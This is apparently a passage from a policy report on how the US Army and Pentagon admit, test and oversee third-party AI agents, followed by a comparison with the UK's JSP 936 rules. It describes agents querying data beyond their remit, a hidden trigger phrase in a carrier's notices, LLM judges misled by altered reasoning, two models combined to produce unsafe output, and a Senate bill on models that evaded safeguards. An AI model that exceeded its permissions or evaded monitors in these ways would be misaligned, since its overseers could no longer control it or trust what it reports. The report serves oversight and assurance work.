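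The Army's account in August 2026 was much better. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernization, told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Other officials said security teams keep scanning the applications afterwards, and the Army has turned away vendors who couldn't meet its requirements. In one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it.

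That incident is the best public sign of progress since the memo, although the Army hasn't disclosed what the investigators found. If it was a false alarm, the monitoring took a working tool away from soldiers, which could be dangerous in a real battle.

### When the outside product is an agent

Axios' count does not separate agents from ordinary applications, so it is unclear how many agents NGC2 already runs. The Army's checks suit ordinary applications better. A code scan can find a badly protected password, but it reveals little about how an agent will behave, because that depends mostly on the agent's model rather than the surrounding code.

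If a company supplied a fixed application to keep artillery batteries stocked with shells, it would read three data feeds that the Army approved in advance and display the shells remaining, whereas an agent would choose what to look up. The agent might query the medical database to predict which roads ambulances will occupy, which could be useful but would give a supply program access to casualty records. Under the conditions in Chiulli's memo, nothing would have stopped that query and no log would have recorded it. The usual precaution is least privilege, which limits each program to the access it needs, but the Army can apply it only once the data layer can distinguish one agent's permissions from another's.

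The agent also calls tools made by other companies. It might query a rival company's route planner for the fastest road to a battery, and the planner might return a warning that road 7 is closed until 4 a.m. If that warning comes from a restricted feed about a special forces operation, the supply agent has received information it had no permission to see, even though each product stayed within its own permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide access uses that access on behalf of a program with narrow access.

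The plan for Maven already includes agents that rely on other companies' products. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a March 2026 example from Palantir in which an outside company's AI detects objects and passes them to Palantir's agents for analysis. If the outside system mistakes a tractor for a launcher, Palantir's agent may reach a wrong conclusion even if its reasoning is sound.

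Updates to agents are also harder to check. When a company changes a fixed application, it delivers new code, which the Army can scan. But a new model can change an agent's behaviour while the code stays the same, as with the pump agent. Silent changes are less likely on classified networks, where installing a model takes a lot of work, but Hegseth's 30-day target for new models will make deliberate changes frequent.

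### How an outside product gets in

The Pentagon launched Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories) in May 2024 as its general approach to admitting third-party software. CDAO's *Open DAGIR* describes three parts: the government owns data infrastructure that contractors operate, buys licences for applications that the whole department needs, and uses a purchasing process to prototype new products and expand the successful ones.

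From a supplier's point of view, the route has roughly three stages.

1. Pilot. The company connects a prototype to the government's data in a development environment. CDAO set one up for Maven to make entry easier for new vendors.
2. Government evaluation. Military staff try the product on a problem that a regional command wants solved. The Pentagon planned to use its quarterly Global Information Dominance Experiments for this, according to Defense Daily.
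3. Transition decision. The Pentagon drops the product, continues the prototype or buys it for regular use. It can also do both of the latter, as it did with a service for exchanging data between networks. CDAO moved that service into production while keeping the prototype agreement open to test further connections.

Under the scheme, the Pentagon paid Palantir $33 million to bring other companies' products onto Maven, Defense Daily reported. Palantir knows the system best, so this was probably the fastest approach. But Palantir also sells its own tools for building agents on Maven, so it had a commercial interest in how easily its competitors could connect. A company in that position could hold competitors back without rejecting them, by answering their technical questions slowly.

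It is unclear whether Open DAGIR is still in force. The Pentagon has not announced its cancellation, and the scheme's official page uses the name the department adopted in 2025, so someone has updated it since then. But CDAO lists Open DAGIR under 2024 and 2025 in its history and omits it from its 2026 efforts. In March 2026, Feinberg ordered the transfer of all Maven contracts to an existing Army enterprise agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

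The name is no longer used, but the January 2026 strategy still calls for open, modular systems, as GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* notes. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) goes further and promises "self-service integrations of new agentic AI" on the common data platform. Self-service is convenient, but when connecting a product is easier than checking it, unassessed applications can end up on the system, as they did on the NGC2 prototype.

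NGC2 has its own process for bringing in companies' software. The Army keeps a general invitation open for two years, accepts proposals throughout and draws up a short list for demonstrations and prototypes. Soldiers then try the products in exercises, and the security reviews that Welch described come before operational use. Like Open DAGIR, this process tests whether a product is useful and whether its code is safe. The public descriptions of both processes include no requirement to test separately how an agent behaves when another company's agent gives it a wrong answer.

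### Who owns the data and the interfaces

Under Open DAGIR, the government was supposed to own the data and let contractors run the systems that handled it. CDAO accordingly described the Maven data environment as government-owned. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, object that Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the government can own the data without owning the software that stores and interprets it.

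The same is probably true of NGC2. Its data layer consists largely of commercial products, and the Army's cost estimate for the first division includes licence fees. Owning the data would let the Army move a copy elsewhere. To replace the supplier, the Army would also need a description of how the data is structured and the right to let other companies use the interfaces, which are the rules applications follow to request and publish information. If Lattice records a damaged truck as one kind of object and a rival's software records it as two, someone has to convert millions of records and change every application that reads them. The Army hasn't published the contract terms that would settle these rights.

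The one real example of a replacement is in the 25th Infantry Division, which had been using Lockheed's data layer for less than a year when the Army chose Anduril's. Zach Kramer of Anduril hoped to finish the change there by the end of 2026, "if not sooner", according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. Anduril's own estimate was therefore about six months for one division, with Lockheed still under contract and helping. A change after five years, across eleven divisions and with a supplier that didn't want to leave, would surely take much longer.

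### Who pays for re-testing

A shared data layer reduces the connections between 40 applications from 780 to 40, but any of the 780 pairs could still interfere with each other. If each application changes once a month, the Army receives 480 updates a year. Testing each updated application alone takes one test per update, while testing it with each of the other 39 takes 18,720 tests a year. If each of those tests took an hour, they would occupy about ten people full time, which the Army could easily afford. If each took a day, they would occupy more than 80 people.

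Most of those pairs never exchange anything important, so testers could skip them if they knew which ones they were. For fixed applications, testers can check the list of connections. But an agent may call a tool it has never called before, so testers would have to keep checking the logs to update the list.

Changes to shared parts affect more pairs of products. If ten of the 40 products are agents that use the same model, a new version of that model affects 345 of the 780 pairs at once. An update to the data layer affects all 780.

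The Army has not said who pays for this work, but its officials expect companies to bear some of the cost. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'*, Jesse Tolleson, a senior acquisition official, advised vendors to invest "ahead of demand" and be ready to integrate. General Dynamics, one of the nine companies with new contracts, can manage that, but a start-up would find it harder. If a check costs $50,000 and the data layer changes monthly, each company would spend $600,000 a year, or about 6% of the average award, on checks for changes it didn't make.

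A fairer rule would charge whoever makes a change for the re-testing it requires. Anduril would pay for the checks that follow an update to Lattice, and an application company would pay when it replaces its model. This would discourage careless updates, but also security fixes, which the Army wants quickly. The Army could solve this by paying for re-testing after security fixes.

### When two suppliers' agents fail together

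Suppose one company's supply agent allocates the number of shells the artillery plan requires plus 10%, and another company's planning agent plans to fire every shell allocated. A battery needs 100 shells. The supply agent allocates 110, the planning agent then plans to fire 110, and the supply agent raises the allocation to 121. After ten cycles, which might take ten minutes, the allocation has reached 100 × 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 259 shells, and other batteries are running short.

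Each agent has followed its specification and would have passed a test on its own. The supply company can truthfully say that a margin is normal, the planning company that it used the figures it received, and Anduril that the data layer delivered every message correctly. Palantir was telling the truth in much the same way in October 2025.

The Army's own organisation doesn't settle who is responsible either. One program manager is responsible for applications and another for data, but this failure arises between two applications that communicate through the data layer. Anduril and Lockheed, as the leads for the two divisions, tailor applications to each unit's needs, so they are best placed to notice the problem. However, it is unclear whether they are liable for a product whose maker has its own contract with the Army. The awards of October 2026 may have made responsibility harder to assign.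 Anduril was responsible for a team of companies under a single agreement in the original prototype, whereas the Army now pays nine application companies under separate awards.

When Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, he promised "clear lines of accountability" and moved the power to authorize the system to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The order establishes who accepts the risk, but not which supplier has to fix a fault that no supplier caused alone.

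The Army could assign each important task, such as resupplying artillery, to a named official who approves the combination of agents that performs it. This official would need the power to stop all the agents, and logs that show which agent sent each figure and which received it. In the example, the log would show the loop within a few rounds. Without a log, investigators would have to reconstruct the loop from the separate records of three companies, each with a reason to blame the others.

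### Many suppliers or one integrator

Army officials told GAO that using several vendors increases innovation and lets the Army revisit its choices as needs and technology change. The parallel prototypes support this, because the Army could compare two data layers in use before committing. Having many suppliers also limits the damage from any one of them. When the monitoring software isolated a suspicious application, the other applications could presumably keep working.

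A single integrator has practical advantages too. Before the Army signed an enterprise contract with Anduril in March 2026, the Pentagon managed more than 120 separate purchases of the company's products, according to the U.S. Army. The contract puts them in one framework and removes the fees that other contractors added when they resold those products. An integrator can also fix a shared fault without first coordinating with sixty companies, and the Army has one company to contact when the system fails.

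The drawback is that the Army comes to depend on Lattice, because each new application written for it makes it harder to replace. The enterprise contract is worth up to $20 billion over ten years. Toh and Mullins see this dependence as part of a longer pattern. In their account, the government increasingly outsourced its technology development from the 1980s on, expecting competition to lower costs, but after the Cold War the industry consolidated into a few dominant firms and costs did not fall. They want the military to keep buying commercial software but rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee the most important parts, above all the data systems, and to accept the initial expense and inefficiency.

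NGC2 mixes the two approaches, with competing applications running on a data layer led by one company. Anduril says that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command-and-control system, but a company can be indispensable without controlling every element. Competition is strongest among the applications, which are already easy to replace. The Army could replace a poor route planner within weeks, while replacing the data layer would disrupt all 40 applications.

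The mixture still seems better than either extreme. Without a common data layer, the Army would again need hundreds of separate connections, and with one supplier for everything it would have no alternative if that supplier's agents performed badly. But the Army, not Anduril, should decide which products to admit, hold the logs and have the right to give the interfaces to a competitor. It could also practise switching suppliers by moving one battalion's data to another company's software during an annual exercise, which would show how long a replacement takes while the Army still has time to renegotiate.

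## What testing can show before an agent is fielded

Re-testing NGC2's products after every change is worth the money only if test results predict well how agents behave in the field. Richard and colleagues studied this for agents in command and control, the work of directing military forces. They concluded that testing can support narrow claims about an agent, such as that it cannot place an order above a cost limit, but not the broad claim that the whole system will behave acceptably. The evidence for a narrow claim can also go out of date, even if the software doesn't change.

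### How the study was done

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents about testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document explained what the practice examines, at which stage and against what criterion. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, and compared those assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as memory that lasts between sessions and the freedom to choose their own sources. They also interviewed about a dozen experts in July and August 2026.

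The researchers inferred the conflicts between agents and test methods from written descriptions of both, without testing any agents. Many of the remedies they discuss come from recent preprints, and nobody has tried these remedies in command and control. Classified programs may already have solved some of the problems. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, which probably matters less because the interviews only supplemented the documents.

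The study also leaves out a large part of the subject because it assesses no method of testing human supervision, which it identifies as an assumption behind tests. Such methods require experiments with human operators, which the 240 practices do not cover. The Pentagon's promises about Agent Network rest on human oversight as well as testing. Richard and colleagues say that, until there are criteria for adequate supervision, the oversight promise depends on an operator's presence, not on evidence that the operator exercises control.

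### The assurance case

An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. For the agent that orders hydraulic pumps, the claim might be that it orders the right part at least 99% of the time when a routine shipment to one base is late. The evidence might be its results on 300 past shipments. The argument would give reasons to expect similar results when sergeants give the agent new shipments.

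Richard and colleagues think the weak part for agents is the argument linking the evidence to the claim. A program office can write a precise claim and collect a lot of evidence, and so satisfy every step of the process, without anyone asking whether the fielded agent is still the one that was tested.

They also separate three jobs that people often treat as one. Testing produces data, and evaluation means judging that data against set criteria. Whoever decides whether to field the agent, usually someone outside the test organisation, then weighs that judgement against military need, cost and schedule. Testers can therefore report a failure rate, but it isn't their job to say whether the rate is acceptable.

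### Eight assumptions

Testers can't try everything, so they choose a few cases to represent the rest. They often sort possible inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour, then try one case from each. Richard and colleagues find eight assumptions behind methods like this and give a hypothetical military example for each.

Three assumptions concern what testers can specify in advance. The first is that cases in the same class behave alike. An agent that allocates forces might propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, or moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester might try only the harmless one. The second is that testers know the inputs. An agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of the sea chooses which sensors to query. If it chooses different sensors when testers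 simulate bad weather, they can't easily tell whether the weather or the choice caused a worse result. The third is that the system's connections are fixed. When an ally's system joins a coalition network, it brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authority, and the certified list of connections is out of date.

Testers make three more assumptions, all about stability. The first is that repeated runs are independent samples of one steady process. But each step an agent takes affects the next, so two headquarters staffs that give the same planning agent the same problem may get different plans without either staff making a mistake. The second is that evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change. But an agent that maintains the naval picture across watches passes on its own guesses along with what the sensors detected. The relieving officer can't tell them apart, and the configuration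 records show no change. The third is that the goal is fixed. But an agent that coordinates several levels of command might reorder its priorities because new intelligence came in or because it misread the commander's intent, and an outside observer couldn't tell which.

The seventh assumption is that parts that work separately will also work together. Suppose a planning agent delegates supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different timetables and different positions for the same forces. The conflict arises only when the plans are combined, so testing each agent separately cannot reveal it. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts by talking to each other, but the planning agent has replaced those conversations.

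The last assumption is that a person can keep up with the agent. If an agent reallocates tasks whenever a unit's status changes, the agent's output determines how much each officer has to check. Officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is most intense.

Several of these problems also arise with people. A captain remembers last month's operation, reads meaning into an order and might write a different plan on Tuesday than on Monday. Armed forces limit the captain's authority, examine performance on sample tasks and require some qualifications to be renewed, without listing everything a captain might do. Richard and colleagues recommend something similar for agents. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because armed forces have centuries of experience with how captains fail but very little with how agents fail.

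### What 300 clean runs are worth

Suppose testers draw 300 late shipments at random and the pump agent handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of 300 successes is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.99%.

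If an agent completes about 300 test runs without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of failure-free runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. A limit of 1% may not be low enough, because at a depot with 200 late shipments a day, a 1% failure rate would mean an average of two wrong orders a day.

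The calculation is correct only for the agent, conditions and scoring that the testers used. If the supplier replaces the model, the testers have 300 runs of the old model and none of the new one. They can still put an upper limit on the new model's failure rate if they know how often the two models place different orders. The new rate can't exceed the old rate plus the share of shipments on which the models differ. If they differ on 5% of shipments, the limit rises from 1% to about 6%. Checking the cases where they differ could lower the limit, and would take less work than testing the new model from scratch.

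If the agent started every test run with an empty memory, none of the 300 runs resembles its condition after three months, when it holds hundreds of notes about slow depots and unreliable carriers. Letting it keep its memory during the test would be more realistic, but the runs would no longer be independent, because a false note from run 12 could affect the 288 runs after it.

Runs can also depend on each other when testers reuse scenarios. Suppose the 300 runs are 10 shipments repeated 30 times each, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given shipment. If no run fails, the testers have only 10 independent successes, and the 95% confidence ceiling on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 26%. Readers couldn't tell from a report of "300 runs without a failure" whether the runs were independent.

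Random sampling measures how often errors arise by chance, so the resulting figure is almost irrelevant when an adversary can cause them on purpose. Suppose one tracking notice in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the agent order the wrong part. A random sample of 300 notices has a 74% chance of missing the phrase. That hardly matters in peacetime, when the phrase causes one error in 1,000 orders. But an enemy who discovers the phrase and gets into the carrier's system can put it in every notice, and the agent will then fail every time. Testers therefore have to search for such weaknesses deliberately. A search that finds none is weaker evidence than a random sample with no errors, because it also depends on how good the searchers were.

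The scoring needs the same scrutiny. If the testers notice only half of the agent's failures, a test with no recorded failures supports an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%.

### Ten narrower claims

No practical number of test runs can justify the claim that an agent is safe in general, so Richard and colleagues divide that claim into ten narrower ones. For each, they look for methods that could supply evidence, including some from aviation, medicine and self-driving cars.

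| Claim | Where the evidence would come from | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one defined role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared range of conditions | In use for self-driving cars, untried in command and control |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks fine | Checks on each step of the trajectory, some by other language models | Early; language-model judges can sort cases but not certify an agent |
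| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | Code that blocks a forbidden tool call | Usable for precise rules, but tried in few operating conditions |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs to set a baseline, then monitoring | Repeated runs are practical now; the monitors are new |
| Testers can find what caused a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replayed runs and altered memories | Techniques exist, but few systems keep the records they need |
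| A correction reaches everything that depends on the old information, in time | Tests of deletion and rollback, and comparison with a frozen copy | Weak, especially once information has spread between agents |
| Evidence about separate agents still holds for the team, or testers can measure and explain the difference | The same scenarios run with different team structures, and attacks on the whole team | Immature, with no common public protocol |
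| Testers can observe and describe what passes between agents | Deliberately distorted messages and structured handovers | Emerging |
| Testers can trace a team's failure to its origin | Planted faults | Long established in engineering, new for teams of agents |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Measures of consistency, tool use and coordination | Early, with thresholds that nobody has validated |

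Defining the agent's role makes the other claims easier to test. The pump agent's role might be limited to ordering routine hydraulic parts at one base, with orders under $4,000. Testers can then draw their 300 shipments from that range, and it is clear that the result does not cover ammunition. Makers of self-driving cars do the same when they declare the conditions in which a car may drive itself, including weather, road type and speed. Battlefield conditions are harder to declare because the enemy tries to create conditions outside the declared ones.

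Checking the trajectory takes a lot of work. Another language model can do it, but its verdicts can be unreliable. On software tasks, judges that gather their own evidence have come close to human reviewers. But Richard and colleagues also cite tests in which no judge did well on every type of task, and in which rewording the scoring instructions without changing their meaning changed the verdict. In another experiment, researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the judge's false-positive rate rose by as much as 90%. An enemy who could influence what an agent writes might therefore also influence the agent's grade.

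Fixed rules seem the most useful of the ten. "No order over $4,000 without approval" is precise enough for ordinary code to enforce, and the code works the same way whichever model the agent uses and whatever it remembers. Two of the three changes that spoiled the evidence from the 300 runs therefore don't affect this evidence. An adversary could still do harm within the rules, for instance by causing many small orders, or could attack the code itself. Some important instructions, such as "don't leave another base short", are too vague to enforce this way. For behaviour that can't be guaranteed on every run, researchers have proposed contracts that an agent must satisfy with at least a stated probability, but testing whether it does so has the same sampling problem as before.

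Testers first run the agent many times on the same task, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record how much its steps and results differ. They later compare its behaviour in use with this baseline to tell whether the agent has changed or is only showing its normal variation. An average success rate can mislead them, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time overall might succeed on nine kinds of task and fail every time on the tenth.

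If the pump agent starts avoiding the northern depot, testers can look for the cause by deleting or changing one stored note at a time while keeping everything else the same. Researchers have compared an agent with a copy that had no memory and shown that memories can change behaviour. The logs of an ordinary run show which notes the agent read, but not which ones affected its behaviour. Testers also need to know where a note came from to judge whether the change was justified. The agent's software has to record this when it stores the note, and few systems in use seem to do so.

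Correcting an agent's mistake may be harder than finding its cause. A sergeant can delete a wrong note about a northern depot, but by then the agent may have used it in a monthly plan and sent a summary to a second agent. Restoring the agent to an earlier state removes the note, but also everything useful the agent has learned since. Researchers have proposed recording which conclusions depend on which notes, so that software can correct every conclusion based on a wrong note, but wrong orders may go out before it has corrected every copy.

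Teams of agents need tests of their own. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models that each complied with less than 3% of harmful requests. Together, the models produced unsafe results 43% of the time. This was a deliberate attack and not a military planning team, but it shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. How software connects the agents can affect results about as much as the choice of model. Differences between team designs are also hard to measure. In seven of ten recent designs, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

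Planting faults in a team of agents is a promising way to learn how errors spread. Testers could change a part number in one agent's message and see which agent detects the error, or whether each repeats it with more confidence. A published list of 14 common failures gives them a starting point. They can't plant a fault that nobody has thought of, so the claim about new abilities and goals depends on monitoring. But a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour may come to classify a slow decline as normal.

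Only a few of the ten claims have methods that a program office could use with some confidence today, mainly fixed rules, repeated runs and planted faults. Richard and colleagues say that narrow claims can be supported if the methods mature. That is a substantial condition for most of the ten.

### Evidence with an expiry date

An agent can change without an update, so re-tests need triggers beyond a new model, tool or data source. These could include a new agent in the team, use outside the declared role, or behaviour that departs from the baseline. Re-testing on a fixed date as well would catch changes that the other triggers miss.

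Some test results should still count after an agent is changed. Richard and colleagues suggest rules for deciding which results still hold after an update. A new truck timetable, for instance, probably has no effect on how the agent reads part numbers. They also point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets medical device makers get approval in advance for a limited range of later changes. A platform owner could likewise approve a range of changes to an agent in advance and require a full re-test only for changes outside it.

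Behaviour triggers are harder to set. The owner can keep a frozen copy of the agent as testers certified it, give the copy a sample of real tasks and compare its choices with those of the agent in use. Suppose two fresh copies of the pump agent disagree on 8% of orders through normal variation. The owner compares 100 orders a week and investigates if the frozen copy and the agent in use disagree on 14 or more. This would cause a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the agent's memory had pushed the true rate of disagreement up to 20%, the check would raise an alarm in about 95% of weeks, but at 10% it would do so in only about one week in eight. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, because the agent in use may have learned something true about the northern depot.

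Nobody knows how large a change in behaviour should lead to a re-test, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal. Richard and colleagues list this calibration problem among the main unresolved issues, though they consider human supervision the largest gap.

The study recommends naming who is responsible for the uncertainty that remains after testing. Testers might report that the pump agent's failure rate is below 1% for routine parts at one base, and that this result is valid until the model changes, the weekly check raises an alarm or six months pass. The official who fields the agent on that basis accepts the risk of whatever the report doesn't cover. When one of the conditions is met, the official has to decide again whether to keep the agent running, limit it to reading stock records or switch it off. Richard and colleagues therefore describe the decision to field as "a continuing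 act". Because officials change posts, the duty should belong to the post rather than the person who first signed.

The American system makes someone responsible for only part of this uncertainty. The official who signs an authorization to operate accepts the security risk, so an agent could have a valid authorization even when the evidence about its behaviour is out of date.

Regular re-testing in which a person checks every run is practical for one important agent, but would be impossible for half a million agents built by staff. If a person takes ten minutes to check each of 300 runs, a re-test takes 50 hours. Repeating it every month to keep up with frequent new models would take 600 hours a year, roughly a third of one person's working time.

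### What the Pentagon has published on testing

The Department of Defense's main public guidance on testing AI during development is its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It gives consensus-based advice on the particular difficulties of testing AI, and covers AI-enabled systems in general. The department wrote it before launching GenAI.mil or Agent Network.

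The Pentagon already knew about some of the difficulties with agents. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 framework in which its AI office states that a combined system can behave in ways that nobody can trace to one component. They also cite a finding by the Pentagon's developmental testing office that monitoring is more mature for data than for agents' behaviour. A data monitor might detect that the carrier's tracking notices have changed format, but not that the agent has stopped using a depot.

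GAO has pressed the Pentagon to make testing in general more continuous. Its 13 recommendations include involving testers in planning a purchase, testing repeatedly with digital copies of a system (digital twins), and continuing to collect users' views. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The changes would suit agents well, since a frozen copy that runs beside the agent in use is one kind of digital twin. But unless the repeated tests are quick, the changes would conflict with Hegseth's January strategy, which lists testing among the blockers to eliminate.

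### What Congress has required

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, and the act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its main provision on assessing AI, Section 1533, orders the Pentagon to create a team, led by its AI chief, that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of a public collection of AI laws.

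| Deadline | What the Pentagon must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Named organisations to lead on AI in particular areas of work |
| 1 June 2027 | Finished the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Closed the team, having chosen a successor |

The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. It must also set "time periods for validating" models. The team could use these periods to give test results an expiry date, but the law doesn't say how long the periods should be or what happens when one ends.

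Section 1533 calls for a framework for models and requires the Pentagon to use it to assess "major" AI systems, but it does not mention agents. If the team takes the word "model" literally, it could test Gemini thoroughly and learn little about the pump agent's permissions, memory or interactions with other agents. The law also calls for levels of assessment that depend on the risk of each use, which leaves room for a broader reading.

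The definition of a major system may leave out important agents. Such a system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or the department's other work, and be connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil as a whole has far more than 500 users, but an agent built by one clerk and shared with forty colleagues does not. A targeting agent that serves one commander's staff could also fall short, unless the Pentagon counts it as part of a larger system such as Maven. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The law also excludes systems used solely for research or testing. That is reasonable for a laboratory prototype, but it means the duty to assess begins only once the system is in use.

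Basumallik and colleagues also criticise the timetable, because the first assessments aren't due until two years after the law passed, while companies release new models many times a year. An office that met Hegseth's target of adopting new models within 30 days might change models several times before anyone assessed its system. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing processes so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether these updates would be coordinated with the slower work under section 1533.

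Other sections of the 2026 act address parts of the problem. Section 1512 required a cybersecurity policy for AI within 180 days and a report on threats and protections by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 1513 requires security standards for AI contractors that cover poisoned data and tampering, but the Pentagon must weigh those standards against how much they would slow AI down. Section 1534 promotes isolated environments where staff can try out AI without affecting live systems. These would be good places to run the 300 shipments, but Basumallik and colleagues note that the law gives little guidance on how to move a successful experiment into real use. Lawfare points to section 6603, which directs the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI based on risk.

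The act deals with agents in section 1535, which creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for very advanced AI. The committee must forecast the development of technologies that include agents. It must also propose a policy for evaluating such systems and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It has no budget or staff of its own. The Pentagon was due to set it up by 1 April 2026, but by the end of June Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it had done so.

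Congress considered going further in the act for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The Senate version called for a department-wide system for deploying agents, according to MeriTalk. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text dated 8 December, has sections on a shared repository for testing, regional test hubs and an alternative testing route for selected programs. A shared repository could help with agents if it showed one office that another had already found a fault in the same model.

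A separate Senate bill would make suppliers keep their information current. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would report security incidents such as the theft of a model within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, they would certify that everything they had submitted was still accurate. These reports could trigger re-tests. Without them, a base that uses the pump agent would have little chance of hearing that its model had misbehaved elsewhere. But the certificate would cover only what the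 supplier knows about its own model and security, not the notes that the pump agent has stored at the base since its last test.

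## British rules and a test of agents trained by an outside supplier

British policy makes officials answerable for how an AI system behaves as well as for its security, unlike an American authorization to operate. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to AI in everything from personnel software to weapons, and from the first idea to disposal. "Must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The cover note calls the policy an "ideal end state" because many of the tools needed to carry it out were still in development. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

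### Who answers for a system

JSP 936 divides responsibility between the operator and other people, who answer for different contributions to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. Each setting in which staff use the system also needs someone who is ultimately accountable.

If the Royal Air Force used the pump agent, the project's senior responsible owner would manage most of the agent's risks. A Responsible AI Senior Officer would make sure the service had suitable rules, training and a way to escalate problems. Each year the service's executive board would send a statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

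Seventeen defence organisations had nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer by October 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers don't develop, test or certify systems, so the Air Force's officer might never see the pump agent's test results. The project's owner is the person to ask about them. When a system passes from its developers to an operational organisation, the senior officer there must understand and accept the risk of using it. No public information about GenAI.mil describes a similar handover for an agent that one office builds and another uses.

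### Grading the risk

Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
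| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

A project can go to ministers because of its ethical risk, even if its cost is too low to send it there. This matters for agents because they can be cheap to build. Uses that contribute to physical attack, or that are novel and contentious, receive special attention.

The rating can be too low because it measures residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose the pump agent proposes two wrong orders a day, and the project assumes that sergeants will catch 90% of them. One wrong order then gets through every five days, and the project might rate the risk as minor. If tired sergeants catch only 30%, seven get through in that time. The senior official who would have questioned the 90% figure never sees the project, because that figure has already lowered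 its rating. The US Air Force trials gave good reasons to doubt such assumptions, so a project should test its sergeants with planted errors before it claims the lower rating.

Outsiders can't check how the ministry would rate a particular agent. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, is not available to the public, according to Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources*.

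### Suppliers, changes and withdrawal

The UK Ministry of Defence holds AI from outside companies to the same standard as AI it builds itself. Its teams must make suppliers demonstrate their competence, and suppliers that build on third-party software must give convincing reasons why that software doesn't undermine confidence in the product. The ministry also requires documented origins for all training and test data, including third-party data. A small company selling an agent built on Gemini or Claude would struggle to comply, because it didn't train the model and probably can't get a full account of the data. Under the policy, ministry teams may have to make up for missing evidence themselves.

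Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre that gives suppliers templates for this evidence. A model card records a model's purpose, performance and limitations. A system card describes the risks of the whole system and the environment it runs in. The system card is probably more useful for an agent, because the model card would be the same whether the agent could only read stock records or could also place orders.

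JSP 936 is less strict about contracts, saying only that they "should consider" support throughout a system's life, including access to data, algorithms and models. A year later, defence organisations told the UK Ministry of Defence that they urgently needed more consistent contract terms. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends redesigning contracts to match how AI works.

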